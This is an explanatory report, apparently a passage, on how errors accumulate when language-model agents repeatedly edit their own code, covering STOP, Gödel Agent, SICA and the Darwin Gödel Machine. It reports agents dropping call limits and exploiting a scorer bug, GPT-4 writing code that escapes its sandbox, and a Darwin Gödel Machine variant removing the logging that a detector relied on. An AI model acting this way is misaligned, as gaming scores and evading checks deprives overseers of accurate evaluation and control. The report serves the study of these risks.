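# Error accumulation in language-model agents that repeatedly modify their own code

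## How an agent changes its own code, and how errors can build up

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs commands, edits files, searches the web and calls other programs until its task is complete. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a model plus a harness. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, produced by training. The harness is the code around the model. It builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls the tools, tracks the task's progress, and repeats the loop of reasoning, acting and observing without a person in between.

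An agent can rewrite the harness that runs it without anyone retraining the model, because a harness consists of text and code, and language models write both. Such a change counts as self-modification when it lasts and later runs use it. These changes can improve performance. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), one language model revised another agent's harness over six rounds, and the share of software-repair tasks that the agent solved rose from 34.0% to 39.2% with all weights fixed. The field is very young. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counted 108 methods by which coding agents change themselves, and 75 of them first appeared in 2026.

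An edit that fixes one fault can introduce another, and the next edit starts from the resulting code. Error accumulation is the build-up of such faults over successive edits.

### The cycle

A cycle of self-modification begins with the current version of the agent, called the parent. The parent attempts a set of tasks while its harness logs every action and result. A scorer, often a set of unit tests, marks each task as solved or failed. An editor, which may be the parent itself or a separate model, reads some of the failures and writes a change. The changed version, called the child, then attempts tasks, and an acceptance rule determines whether it becomes a parent or is discarded.

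*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a careful version of this cycle, modelled on how software teams release updates. A language model reads the logs, but never the agent's code, and labels visible errors, such as a missing step or an invalid argument to a tool. Scripts count the labels, and the editor uses the counts to write one candidate version. The candidate runs on the same tasks as the current version, and the acceptance rule compares the two task by task. A set of held-out tasks is used only after development ends, so it does not influence which edits are written or chosen.

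Zhou and colleagues write the last step as a formula. If A(t) is the agent at round t, then A(t+1) is the edited version when the rule accepts the edit, and A(t) otherwise. Every later round therefore builds on the accepted edits, including any errors in them.

### What an edit can change

An agent's "own code" can mean its harness or a program it wrote earlier, and errors in the two have different effects. An error in the harness can affect every task the agent attempts afterwards. When the agent extends an earlier program, the harness doesn't change, so an error affects only later work on that program. Zhou and colleagues firmly distinguish the two cases, noting that a correct patch improves the software being repaired but is not evidence that the agent has become better at repairing software. In both cases, though, the agent's next change starts from its own earlier output.

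Training can also change an agent's weights, but that is outside the subject of this report. What a model learns this way is much harder to trace or reverse than a harness edit, which a person can read line by line and undo. Only 14 of the 108 methods in the survey by Zhou and colleagues mainly target the weights.

### Repair, breakage and net score change

When a parent and its child are tested on the same N tasks, a repair is a task that the parent fails and the child solves, and a breakage is a task that the parent solves and the child fails. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (He, 2026) defines the net score change as the number of repairs minus the number of breakages, all divided by N.

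The net change in score hides how many tasks an edit repairs and how many it breaks. He analysed the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits itself and keeps variants based on their benchmark scores. A typical edit repairs about 7 of 58 tasks and breaks about 6, so about 13 outcomes change while the score moves by about one. Some of these changes are noise, since a language model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next without any edit. Zhang also objects that averages hide such changes, and instead tracks the share of the parent's failures that the child repairs and the share of the parent's successes that it breaks.

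Editing models often break tasks that an agent already passed, partly because they work from the tasks it failed. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), the editing model had to predict the effects of its own edits. It correctly named in advance 51.4% of the tasks that its edits fixed, but only 11.1% of the tasks that they broke.

### A toy model of accumulation

The following model is an illustration, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent solves. Suppose that each edit repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share b of the successes, and that the agent keeps every edit. One edit then moves p to

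p′ = (1 − b)·p + r·(1 − p)

The share of tasks solved, p, stops changing when repairs equal breakages, or r(1 − p) = bp. This gives a limit of p = r/(r + b). Each edit multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − r − b. If an agent solves 60% of its tasks and r and b are both 10%, the limit is 50% and the distance shrinks by a fifth with each edit. Over five edits, the share solved falls to 58.0%, 56.4%, 55.1%, 54.1%, and then 53.3%.

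Equal rates of repair and breakage make this agent worse because it has more successes to lose than failures to fix. An agent that started at 20% would climb to the same 50%. Accumulation therefore does not always lead to decline. The effect of the starting point fades over time, and the ratio of the two rates determines where the agent ends up.

In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) published this same recurrence for a simpler task, in which a model answers a question and then repeatedly revises its answer. They estimated the two rates from a single round of revision, predicted the later rounds, and compared the prediction with five measured rounds across eight models and eight datasets. The curves matched closely, and runs that began at different accuracies converged to the same value. This success may not carry over to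 agents that edit their own code, because such an agent changes the system that makes the edits, while in this set-up the model stays the same and each revision sees only the previous answer.

### When a worse agent is also a worse editor

Damage feeds back when the repair rate depends on the agent's own quality, so that a weaker agent repairs less. We can model this as r = a·p, where a is a constant. Repair and breakage then balance when a·p·(1 − p) = b·p, and the solved share settles at 1 − b/a if b < a. If b is equal to or greater than a, the only equilibrium is zero. This is compounding, which differs from accumulation mainly in how the solved share responds to a rise in breakage.

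| Assumption | Start | After 5 edits | After 20 edits | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed repair: r = 10%, b = 10% | 60% | 53.3% | 50.1% | 50% |
| Fixed repair: r = 10%, b = 20% | 60% | 37.8% | 33.4% | 33.3% |
| Repair tied to quality: a = 0.2, b = 10% | 60% | 55.4% | 51.0% | 50% |
| Repair tied to quality: a = 0.2, b = 20% | 60% | 36.0% | 16.9% | 0% |

At 10% breakage, the two versions have the same limit and are hard to tell apart over the first few edits. Doubling the breakage to 20% lowers the final score of the agent with fixed repair by a third. The compounding agent slowly loses its entire score, but after five edits an observer still could not tell which of the two processes was at work.

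It is an open question whether improvements compound in real agents, with better parents making better edits. An analysis of the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs did not find this effect. The estimated slope was −0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02. This evidence comes from one system with one pair of language models, but it is a reason to test whether r = a·p holds in each case rather than treat it as a law.

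Both versions also assume that the child runs. An edit is viable if it leaves a running agent. If 95% of edits are viable and nobody restores an earlier version after a failure, the chance that 20 edits in a row are all viable is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. Real rates can be far lower. In one count, only 49% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's attempts to edit itself on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, produced a working agent. At that rate, the chance that five edits in a row all succeed is less than 3%.

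### How an error spreads

The simplest way for errors to build up is through inheritance. A faulty line in the parent's harness stays in the child unless an edit removes it. Children inherit good traits too. In the Darwin Gödel Machine run on SWE-bench, He estimated that each extra point in a parent's score was associated with 0.65 extra points in its child's. The toy model represents inheritance by starting each edit from the last value of p.

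An error can also damage the editor. Wang and colleagues tested this directly by letting the editing model rewrite its own prompts, tools and notes as well as the other agent's harness. When it could not try out a draft, it wrote untested lessons into its own harness, and in six rounds it never produced a version that beat the starting one on the validation tasks. When it could first run a draft on a training task, the final version solved about 41% of the test tasks, the best result in that comparison. Each setting was run only once, so the lead over an ordinary, fixed editor, which reached 39.2%, means little. The failure to improve at all without trial runs is more striking, and it is what a falling r would look like.

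The remaining way errors can build up is through the tests. Some agents write their own tests and may change them together with the code they check, so a wrong edit can pass a wrong test. The measured score then stays high while the true p falls, and the acceptance rule relies on the misleading score. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey of such risks, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) treat error accumulation, evaluator drift and inheritance by later systems as separate phenomena that may overlap. They also warn against inferring inheritance too quickly, because two descendants can fail alike without having inherited the fault from a common source.

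### Acceptance rules, archives and rollback

An acceptance rule that measured p exactly and discarded every child with a negative net score change would prevent p from falling. A stricter rule might discard any child that breaks a solved task. That would set b to zero, and in the model with fixed repair the limit would become 100%. Yang and colleagues derive the same result for answers when a perfect verifier protects the correct ones. But a rule accepts or rejects whole edits, so if a typical edit repairs 7 tasks and breaks 6, the stricter rule would discard nearly all edits, along with their repairs.

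*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) reports how often that conflict occurs. Its acceptance rule replays earlier situations with the proposed change in place. Of the 383 candidates that the rule rejected on replay evidence, 211 (55%) improved the failure that prompted them but degraded protected behaviour. A rule that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Each round inspected at most two protected cases, so the true number of conflicts may well be higher. Performance also declined as rules that had each passed the check accumulated. The toy model cannot reproduce this decline because it treats edits as independent, whereas edits that are harmless individually can interfere with each other.

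Rollback restores an earlier version after a bad change, so a crash wastes one attempt instead of ending the run. If 95% of edits are viable, 20 attempts yield 19 working edits on average. An archive stores many earlier versions, any of which can be the next parent. In the model, the next edit can then start from the version with the best p so far, or from one that looked mediocre but leads to better versions later. Both methods depend on detecting the damage. If the test misses a fault, rollback will not remove it and the archive will keep it.

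### Proof, and what replaced it

The ideal behind these systems is older than language models. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program whose initial code contains a problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms about its hardware, its environment, its own code and the utility it should maximise. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it immediately would yield higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. The machine rewrites itself only when the searcher finds both, and the rewrite may replace any part of the code, including the proof searcher.

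"Leaving the code as it is" includes the option of searching further and switching later to something better. A proof that switching now is better therefore covers those alternatives too, which is how Schmidhuber shows that each rewrite is globally optimal, relative to the axioms. The guarantee concerns expected utility, so a rewrite could still break individual tasks if gains elsewhere outweighed the losses. The machine must ignore every improvement whose value it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. This would rule out practically every edit to a harness around a language model, because nobody can derive the model's behaviour from axioms. Today's self-modifying agents run the child on tasks and use its score instead of a proof.

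Systems vary a great deal in how they check a child, the modified version of the agent. Some have no check, or check only whether the child starts. Others detect some of the damage with a partial check, such as a few old tests, a replay of selected cases, or tests that the agent wrote itself. An external check is a measurement that the agent can neither write nor alter, such as a benchmark whose tests it cannot access.

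Even a check that misses most errors can greatly reduce how much corruption builds up. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) analyses a long chain in which each step corrupts the work with probability g and a check catches a share ρ of the corruption passed down from earlier steps. As the chain grows, the corrupted share approaches g/(g + ρ − gρ). If g is 10%, everything eventually becomes corrupted without a check, but the corrupted share settles at 31% if the check catches a quarter of the inherited corruption and 16% if it catches 60%. Measured catch rates for harness edits fall in a similar range, although they count rejected edits rather than inherited corruption. In *Small but Mighty* (2026), a small coding agent's existing tests rejected 25.3% of the edits that changed its behaviour. A test suite generated from the unmodified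 code rejected 59.9%, but also rejected 4.0% of the harmless edits. The formula is optimistic in assuming that the check keeps catching the same share. An agent that writes both the code and the tests is likely to miss the same error in both, and again in the next version.

An external check removes that dependence but can still be noisy. *PACE* (2026) likens an agent that keeps any edit raising its score on a small, reused set of tasks to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and reports whichever results are significant. Some of the edits the agent keeps raised the score only by chance, and some do harm. Although the agent cannot tamper with the score, a gap grows between the score and the agent's true ability, and only held-out tasks can reveal this gap.

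## Early self-editing agents: STOP, Gödel Agent and SICA

STOP (the Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023), Gödel Agent (2024) and SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent, 2025) were among the first systems in which a language model rewrites the code that calls it. Later systems have overtaken their scores. On a shared set of 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked part of SWE-bench, *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists 50.0% for SICA, 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 56.7% for a successor to it. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a later system that reached 78.3%. The underlying language models also differ, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the agents' code. The early systems are still informative about error accumulation because each responded differently to an edit that made it worse.

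### STOP: an improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, begin with a short program called the seed improver. It takes a piece of code, a utility function that scores such code, and access to a language model. It asks the model for several improved versions, scores them and returns the best. Nothing in this procedure depends on what the code does, so the seed improver can take its own source code as input. The result is a second improver, which rewrites itself into a third, and so on. If I(t) is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model, then

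I(t) = I(t−1)(û, I(t−1), L)

Here û is the "meta-utility", the score of an improver. STOP computes it by running the improver on a set of ordinary programming tasks and averaging the scores of the solutions it returns. This measures self-improvement only indirectly because, as Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that does better on ordinary tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

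The main test task was learning parity with noise. Each ten-bit string has a label that records whether the number of ones at a fixed set of undisclosed positions is odd or even. A program receives 100 labelled strings, a few with wrong labels, and must then label new ones. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. Zelikman and colleagues tested the improvers on 50 held-out instances of the task.

STOP's average accuracy over five runs rose during the first three rounds with GPT-4, but fell with GPT-3.5 and with Mixtral, an open model. Only three of the 25 GPT-3.5 runs gained at least 3%. The starting scores did not predict this difference between models. The seed improver scored 65% with GPT-3.5 and 61% with GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 wrote more ambitious solutions that ran out of time, such as training a neural network for a thousand passes over the data.

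GPT-3.5 failed in two ways that did not appear with GPT-4. In one, its edits did little harm to short task solutions but damaged the improver itself. One such edit replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line. If that probability were 2%, for example, a 10-line solution would be unchanged 82% of the time, but a 60-line improver only 30% of the time. A test on short programs would therefore understate the damage to a long one.

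The other failure stopped the process altogether. When most candidates made things worse, the best-scoring one could be an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged. Such an improver does no harm on ordinary tasks, but when applied to its own code, it returns that code unchanged too. In the toy model, both repair and breakage drop to zero. Mixtral's scores fell more slowly than GPT-3.5's, partly because its edits were mostly small and harmless, such as rewording a prompt or adding documentation.

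The gains with GPT-4 extended beyond the parity task. Zelikman and colleagues tested one of the better improvers, produced after four rounds, on five other problems without further self-editing. It beat the seed improver on all five. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%, while on a version of the quadratic assignment problem it rose only from 20.6% to 22.1%. Because they chose a good improver, the test shows what a successful run can produce but is weak evidence about the typical run.

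STOP's weak point is that its outer loop installs whatever the improver returns at the end of a round without comparing it to the previous version. The improver picks the best of the candidates within that round, but Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that any attempt can lower performance and that this "can lead to further deterioration". The selection step is also part of the code being revised, so a bad edit can damage STOP's ability to reject later ones.

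In STOP, a bad edit could raise the score. The seed improver's prompt included limits on how often it could call the language model. Revised versions often left these limits out for simplicity, and when nothing else enforced them, versions that ignored them scored higher and were selected. The scoring code also did not expect an array of a certain shape, and an edited program that returned one received an accuracy of over 1000%. GPT-4, the stronger model, was more likely than GPT-3.5 to write code that would run outside the sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it. Among 10,000 rewrites of the seed improver, 0.42% of GPT-4's contained such code, compared with 0.12% of GPT-3.5's. A written warning in the code did not lower either rate.

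### Gödel Agent: edits to a running program

Gödel Agent (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) changes its own code while it runs, whereas STOP writes a new program in each round. It does this through monkey patching, a technique that replaces functions in the memory of a running Python program. The agent can rewrite both its solver, which answers the tasks, and its improvement code, which decides what to change. At each step a language model chooses among four basic actions: reading the current code, testing the solver, replacing code, and calling the improvement function again. The next call uses the new code, so a faulty edit can take effect before the agent has tested it.

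In the main experiments, GPT-4o wrote the edits and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran the solver. One benchmark was MGSM, a set of maths word problems in several languages. The solver began with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step. With GPT-3.5, this method scores 28.0% on MGSM. The agent edited itself for up to 30 steps, using 128 validation questions for feedback, and the final solver scored 64.2% on 800 held-out questions. Thirty independent samples from GPT-4o with the starting prompt scored around 30%, so the gain probably did not come from picking a lucky attempt.

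Yin and colleagues then ran the optimisation 100 times on MGSM to see how often it went wrong:

- 4% of the runs terminated unexpectedly.
- 92% had a temporary fall in performance.
- 14% ended with a solver worse than the initial one.

These groups can overlap, but even if every run that ended badly was among the 92 with a temporary fall, at least 78 of the 100 runs got worse after a bad edit and still finished no lower than they began. The crashes typically happened after the agent edited its improvement code, which left it unable to make another change.

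A viable edit could still produce a bad solver. An intermediate version from one MGSM run solved word problems by looking for keywords. If the text contained "sum" or "total", it added all the numbers; if it contained "times", it multiplied the first two; and if no keyword matched, it answered zero. This solver would fail on almost any problem that takes two steps.

Gödel Agent has separate defences against crashes and against bad edits that run without crashing. When an action raises an error, the error handler stops the current sequence of actions and passes the error message to the next step, where the language model can respond to it. Without this handler, the MGSM score fell from 64.2% to 49.4%, the largest loss in a test that removed four of the agent's tools one at a time. Removing the tool for planning before acting lowered the score to 50.8%.

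An error handler can't detect a solver that runs without crashing but gives wrong answers. To catch one, the agent relies on its validation score and its own judgement. Its standing instructions tell it to "backtrack, restore the original state, or find an alternative solution" if a bug persists. No fixed rule forces it to roll back. Yin and colleagues credit the recoveries to the agent's ability to change direction or return to an earlier algorithm, but their robustness analysis does not count how often it did either. In the 14% of cases that ended below the start, the agent's discretion was not enough. A fixed rule that returned the version with the best validation score would probably have prevented many of these failures.

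After a failure, an agent can sometimes do better by writing a new program than by restoring old code. In a case study on the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the agent tried six times to improve a solver based on a language model and failed each time. It then replaced the solver with an ordinary search program, which solved every puzzle.

### SICA: the best version so far makes the next edit

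*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes SICA, a general coding agent that can edit its entire codebase. After each edit, an outer loop runs the new version on a set of benchmarks and stores its results in an archive. The loop then follows a fixed rule and selects the version with the highest utility so far to make the next edit. That version reads the archive, chooses an improvement and edits its own code to produce the next version. If the new version is worse than its parent, the parent still has the highest utility and makes the next edit as well.

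The utility combines benchmark score, cost and time:

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 s)

Higher cost and time lower the utility only up to limits of $10 and 300 seconds per problem, and running out of time halves an agent's utility. Saving 30 seconds per problem adds as much utility as raising the score by five percentage points, so the "best" version is not always the one that solves the most tasks.

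Robeyns and colleagues ran 15 iterations, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for about $7,000. Their benchmarks included 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 50 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. Version 0 is the starting agent. The middle column gives the edit that produced each later version, where the paper lists one.

| Version | Edit | SWE-bench Verified subset | LiveCodeBench |
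|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 17% | 65% |
| 1 | Tool that picks an editing method | 14% | 62% |
| 2 | Faster overwriting of files | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | Editing by differences between versions | 22% | 64% |
| 4 | Simpler tests for the editing tool | 38% | 54% |
| 5 | Summaries of code context | 30% | 59% |
| 6 | Clean-up of editing inputs | 37% | 64% |
| 7 | Verification of file edits | 33% | 58% |
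| 8 | Shorter output after edits | 27% | 64% |
| 9 | Symbol finder based on code structure | 47% | 61% |
| 10 | Routing of file-editing tasks | 46% | 66% |
| 11 | Special handling of large files | 44% | 70% |
| 12 | Symbol finder combined with text search | 44% | 64% |
| 13 | Shorter, context-dependent differences | 27% | 61% |
| 14 | Faster parsing in the symbol finder | 53% | 67% |
| 15 | Not listed | 51% | 71% |

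The score on the SWE-bench subset rose from 17% to 53%, but it fell at eight of the 15 steps. Small falls are weak evidence of a real decline, because with 50 tasks, chance variation in the agent's answers can give a single score a standard error of up to 7 points. The overall rise is more reliable than any one step, since the first eight versions average 26% and the last eight 42%. Gains are much harder to attribute to individual edits. The jump from 22% to 38% at version 4 followed an edit that mainly simplified some tests, and the LiveCodeBench score fell by ten points at the same step.

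The archive lets the loop skip a bad version, such as version 13. Its score on the SWE-bench subset dropped by 17 points, and it was slower and more expensive than version 12, so the selection rule would not have chosen it as the next editor. Version 14, which refined the symbol finder from version 12, reached the highest score of the run. If the loop had always continued from the latest version, version 14 would have had to build on the damaged code.

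The reported rise in SICA's score overstates how much better it became at solving software problems. Robeyns and colleagues say that their five-minute time limit probably lowered the early scores, and that much of the initial gain came from faster file editing. They also used the same tasks to choose between versions and to report the result, so the run has no held-out score.

The edits made little difference on reasoning tasks. A second experiment tested the agent on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The agent could pass these to o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, which scores 87% and 79% on them by itself. The whole agent averaged only 76% across the two. In many runs the main agent just passed the problem to o3-mini. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that components added to encourage reasoning interrupted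 the model's own chain of thought and lowered its performance. If so, the code around the model could still worsen results even though it had little room to improve them.

### Poor early ideas

The archive kept later agents from inheriting bad code, but bad ideas could still influence them. Robeyns and colleagues report that the first features an agent proposed often shaped the later ones, which became variations on the same theme. A poor start, such as a fixation on caching open files, often lowered the quality of later suggestions. They expect this to make results vary more from run to run, but this is based on observation, and they do not report a set of repeated runs that would measure the variation.

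The list of edits fits their account, since at least nine of the 14 changes concern file editing or the display of edits. However, one of SICA's benchmarks tested file editing directly, so the agent could also have kept working on it to raise its score. Zelikman and colleagues noticed a similar narrowing in STOP, where later edits tended to refine the central idea of an earlier one, for instance by adding caching. Exceptions included a run that introduced a new search strategy in its seventh round.

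The toy model leaves out this form of accumulation. An early idea can change which edits the agent proposes, making later edits less valuable even when every version passes its tests. Rollback doesn't help much if the next editor reads the same archive and reaches the same conclusion.

### How much depended on the language model

STOP gives the most direct evidence that self-editing needs a capable model, because Zelikman and colleagues changed only the model. Weaker models could have a lower repair rate, a higher breakage rate, or both, and the results do not show which. STOP also suggests that a better harness and a larger budget might make up for some of a model's weakness.

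Robeyns and colleagues also found that smaller models could run the basic SICA agent and solve many of the benchmark tasks, but that improving the agent required a powerful model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) later reused SICA's code and found in preliminary trials that the open model gpt-oss-120b was too weak for the self-improvement step. The paper attributes this partly to SICA's prompt, which gives a broad instruction to make the agent better at writing code and does not warn against particular mistakes. The strength a model needs may therefore depend on how much guidance the harness provides.

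When Yin and colleagues lifted the restrictions on Gödel Agent, its MGSM score rose to 90.6%, mainly because in some tasks the agent began asking GPT-4o for help instead of relying on GPT-3.5. An edit like this makes the agent more useful, but it is little evidence that the agent has become better at designing agents.

### What happened to a bad edit

| System | When an edit took effect | What followed if it lowered performance |
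|---|---|---|
| STOP | In the next round, if the current improver returned it | The damaged improver wrote the next version |
| Gödel Agent | At once, in the running program | It stayed until the agent repaired or reversed it |
| SICA | As the next editor, if its utility was the highest so far | It stayed in the archive, and an earlier version made the next edit |

Zhou and colleagues explain that adopting a change early makes use of fresh feedback but may rest on incomplete evidence, while waiting allows a broader test but delays the benefit. Gödel Agent is the extreme case of early adoption. Thirty steps on each of its four benchmarks cost about $15 in total, so a bad edit was cheap to make and replace. SICA could reject a change only after a long editing session and a full benchmark run, which is why Robeyns and colleagues describe settling on a bad idea as costly.

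The systems differ in their tasks, models and budgets, so we can't tell from their scores how much SICA's selection rule helped. A test within one system gives more direct evidence. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that its system made very little progress on SWE-bench without its archive, when the latest agent always made the next edit.

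## The Darwin Gödel Machine: edits kept by benchmark score

SICA always let its best version so far make the next edit. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every version that still works and picks the next parent at random, with weighted odds, so a version with a mediocre score can still have descendants. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) names the system after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after finding a proof, and biological evolution, where variants arise first and face selection afterwards. The paper's code repository links to the model outputs from the experiments, and a later analysis by He used them to examine how single edits affected the agents.

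### One round of self-editing

A run starts with one simple agent, which consists of a language model, a short prompt and two tools. One tool runs shell commands. The other can only view or overwrite whole files. In the main experiment, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, and the system made 80 attempts to produce a new agent.

Each attempt begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If α is an agent's benchmark score and n is the number of its working children, its weight in the lottery is

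w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The weight is the product of two factors. The first rises with the agent's score, from 0.047 for an agent that solves 20% of the tasks to 0.5 for one that solves 50%. The second falls as the agent has more working children. With nine working children, the 50% agent's weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent at 20%. Every agent that hasn't solved all the tasks keeps some chance of selection.

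The system then chooses what the parent should work on. Zhang and colleagues wrote three general goals for the SWE-bench runs: avoiding empty patches (attempts that end without any change to the code), coping with inputs too long for the model, and coping with the randomness of the model's output. The system picks each goal at most a quarter of the time, and picks two of them only when the parent has shown the problem. In the remaining 42% to 75% of cases, depending on the parent, it draws one of the parent's failed tasks at random.

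For a failed task, a separate reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, writes a diagnosis based on the parent's code, the log of the attempt, the parent's patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. The model is prompted to propose a single improvement that would help with any software project and to write it like a feature request. The parent then implements this request in its own code without seeing the failure that led to it.

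The child first attempts 10 tasks, which test whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents in the archive attempts another 140. Testing in stages saves money, since running an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350.

Finally, the system discards the child if it doesn't run or can no longer edit code. Otherwise, it adds the child to the archive, even if the child scores below its parent on the benchmark. The score matters later, when the system chooses parents by lottery and seldom picks low-scoring agents. Agents with harmful edits therefore stay in the archive but seldom have descendants.

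The score is an external check because the agents cannot edit the benchmark's tests, the archive or the process that randomly selects which agents to modify. However, o1 reads the hidden tests of failed tasks when it proposes edits, and the same tasks then determine the scores, so the tests are not held out. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits by hand and found no task solutions written into the agents' code. In a separate experiment with a different scoring function, one variant raised its score by removing the logging that the researchers' detector relied on.

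### The rise to 50%

The best score in the archive rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over the 80 attempts. OpenHands, a hand-designed agent, scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks, also with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was the strongest open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. The DGM run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

Most of the edits behind the best agent are easy to understand. One let the agent view a range of lines instead of a whole file. Another let it replace an exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file, using a command that failed if the text was missing or appeared more than once. A third checked the agent's finished patch and, if it was empty or changed only test files, restored the original code and had the agent try again, up to three attempts in all.

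The text-swapping edit was especially fruitful, and many later agents descend from it. Another agent in the archive also tried to gain finer control over edits, but with a more complicated tool that had separate modes for files, lines and pieces of text. Zhang and colleagues use this pair to illustrate that the same idea can lead to very different performance depending on how an agent implements it, which means that a correct diagnosis doesn't guarantee a good edit.

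The best agent's lineage also includes two agents, from attempts 4 and 56, that scored below their parents. In both cases a later descendant beat every agent before it. A system that always discarded lower-scoring children would have ended this lineage at attempt 4.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. First, the test covers a narrow range of software, since the first 60 tasks all come from two Python projects, Django and Sphinx, and the other 140 from Django and Astropy. Second, the gain shrank on a larger set of tasks when Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system again on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The best score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on a set of up to 60 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent scored about the same on both, so the small set was not easier for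 it. Choosing the winner by a noisy score probably explains part of the difference between the two gains.

Some of the improvement carried over to tasks the system had never used. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. The best agent from the Polyglot run gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% against the starting agent's 20.0%. Changing the language model gave similarly uneven results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5% on SWE-bench against 19.0% for the starting agent, while the best Polyglot agent scored 36.8% on Polyglot against 35.6%. The Polyglot gain of about one point is weak evidence that the improvements generalise across models, though Zhang and colleagues count it as such.

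### Three runs with a part removed

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions. The first had no archive, and the latest working agent always made the next edit. The second kept the archive, but the starting agent wrote every edit. The third followed SICA's rule of always using the best agent so far as the parent.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | Attempts that gave a working agent (SWE-bench) |
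|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Fixed editor | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| Best agent always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not reported |

The last row allows a comparison that SICA's results could not. Within one system, continuing from the best agent worked much better than continuing from the latest one, and choosing an agent by lottery worked better still. The order is the same on both benchmarks, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

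How much the gaps can be trusted depends on how much scores vary between runs. Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Scores of 28% and 30% are clearly low by comparison. They report no repeat runs for SWE-bench, where a run costs far more.

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper attributes the fixed editor's weaker result to the fact that it doesn't improve along with the agent. Editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at editing itself, and its improvements should compound. With the fixed editor, gains came early and then tapered off. For the run without an archive, the paper suggests that a bad edit makes later improvements harder to achieve. Both explanations concern how one edit affects the next, which a final score doesn't measure.

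### What an average edit was worth

He compared each child in the logs with its parent on the tasks that both had attempted. A typical edit in the main run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The average change in score was close to zero in all three SWE-bench runs in the logs.

| SWE-bench run | Edits compared | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 39 | +1.1 points | 7.2 points |
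| Fixed editor | 24 | −0.7 points | 6.9 points |
| No archive | 25 | +0.1 points | 3.3 points |

Each of these averages is within about one standard error of zero, so the logs don't show that the average edit helped in any of the runs. Even if the gain of 1.1 points were real, it would be less than one task in 58.

Part of the full system's spread of 7.2 points is noise, since Zhang and colleagues evaluated each agent only once. The run without an archive provides an estimate of that noise. If the edits in that run had no effect, their spread of 3.3 points would be entirely noise. Removing the same amount of noise from the full system's spread leaves √(7.2² − 3.3²), or about 6.4 points. On this estimate, the edits in the main run changed the agents' performance considerably, making it worse about as often as better.

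Edits made for a named goal that people had written raised the score by 0.34 points on average across the three runs, about the same as the 0.33 points for edits based on a failure that o1 had diagnosed. The named goals did seem to affect the problems they targeted. Among working children tested on at least 50 tasks, those with the goal of avoiding empty patches cut the rate of empty patches by 10.3 points, compared with 1.7 points for the others. But this comparison leaves out the edits that failed. Only 18% of attempts at the long-input goal produced a working child that was tested on that many tasks, compared with 40% of other attempts. When He counted every attempt, neither of the two goals he could test had a statistically clear benefit.

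### Did the edits fix the failures that prompted them?

Because o1 reads about a specific failure, the resulting edit may be more likely to repair that failure than others. Comparing the agent's results on the failed task before and after the edit can't test this, because the agent could succeed the second time through a general improvement or by chance.

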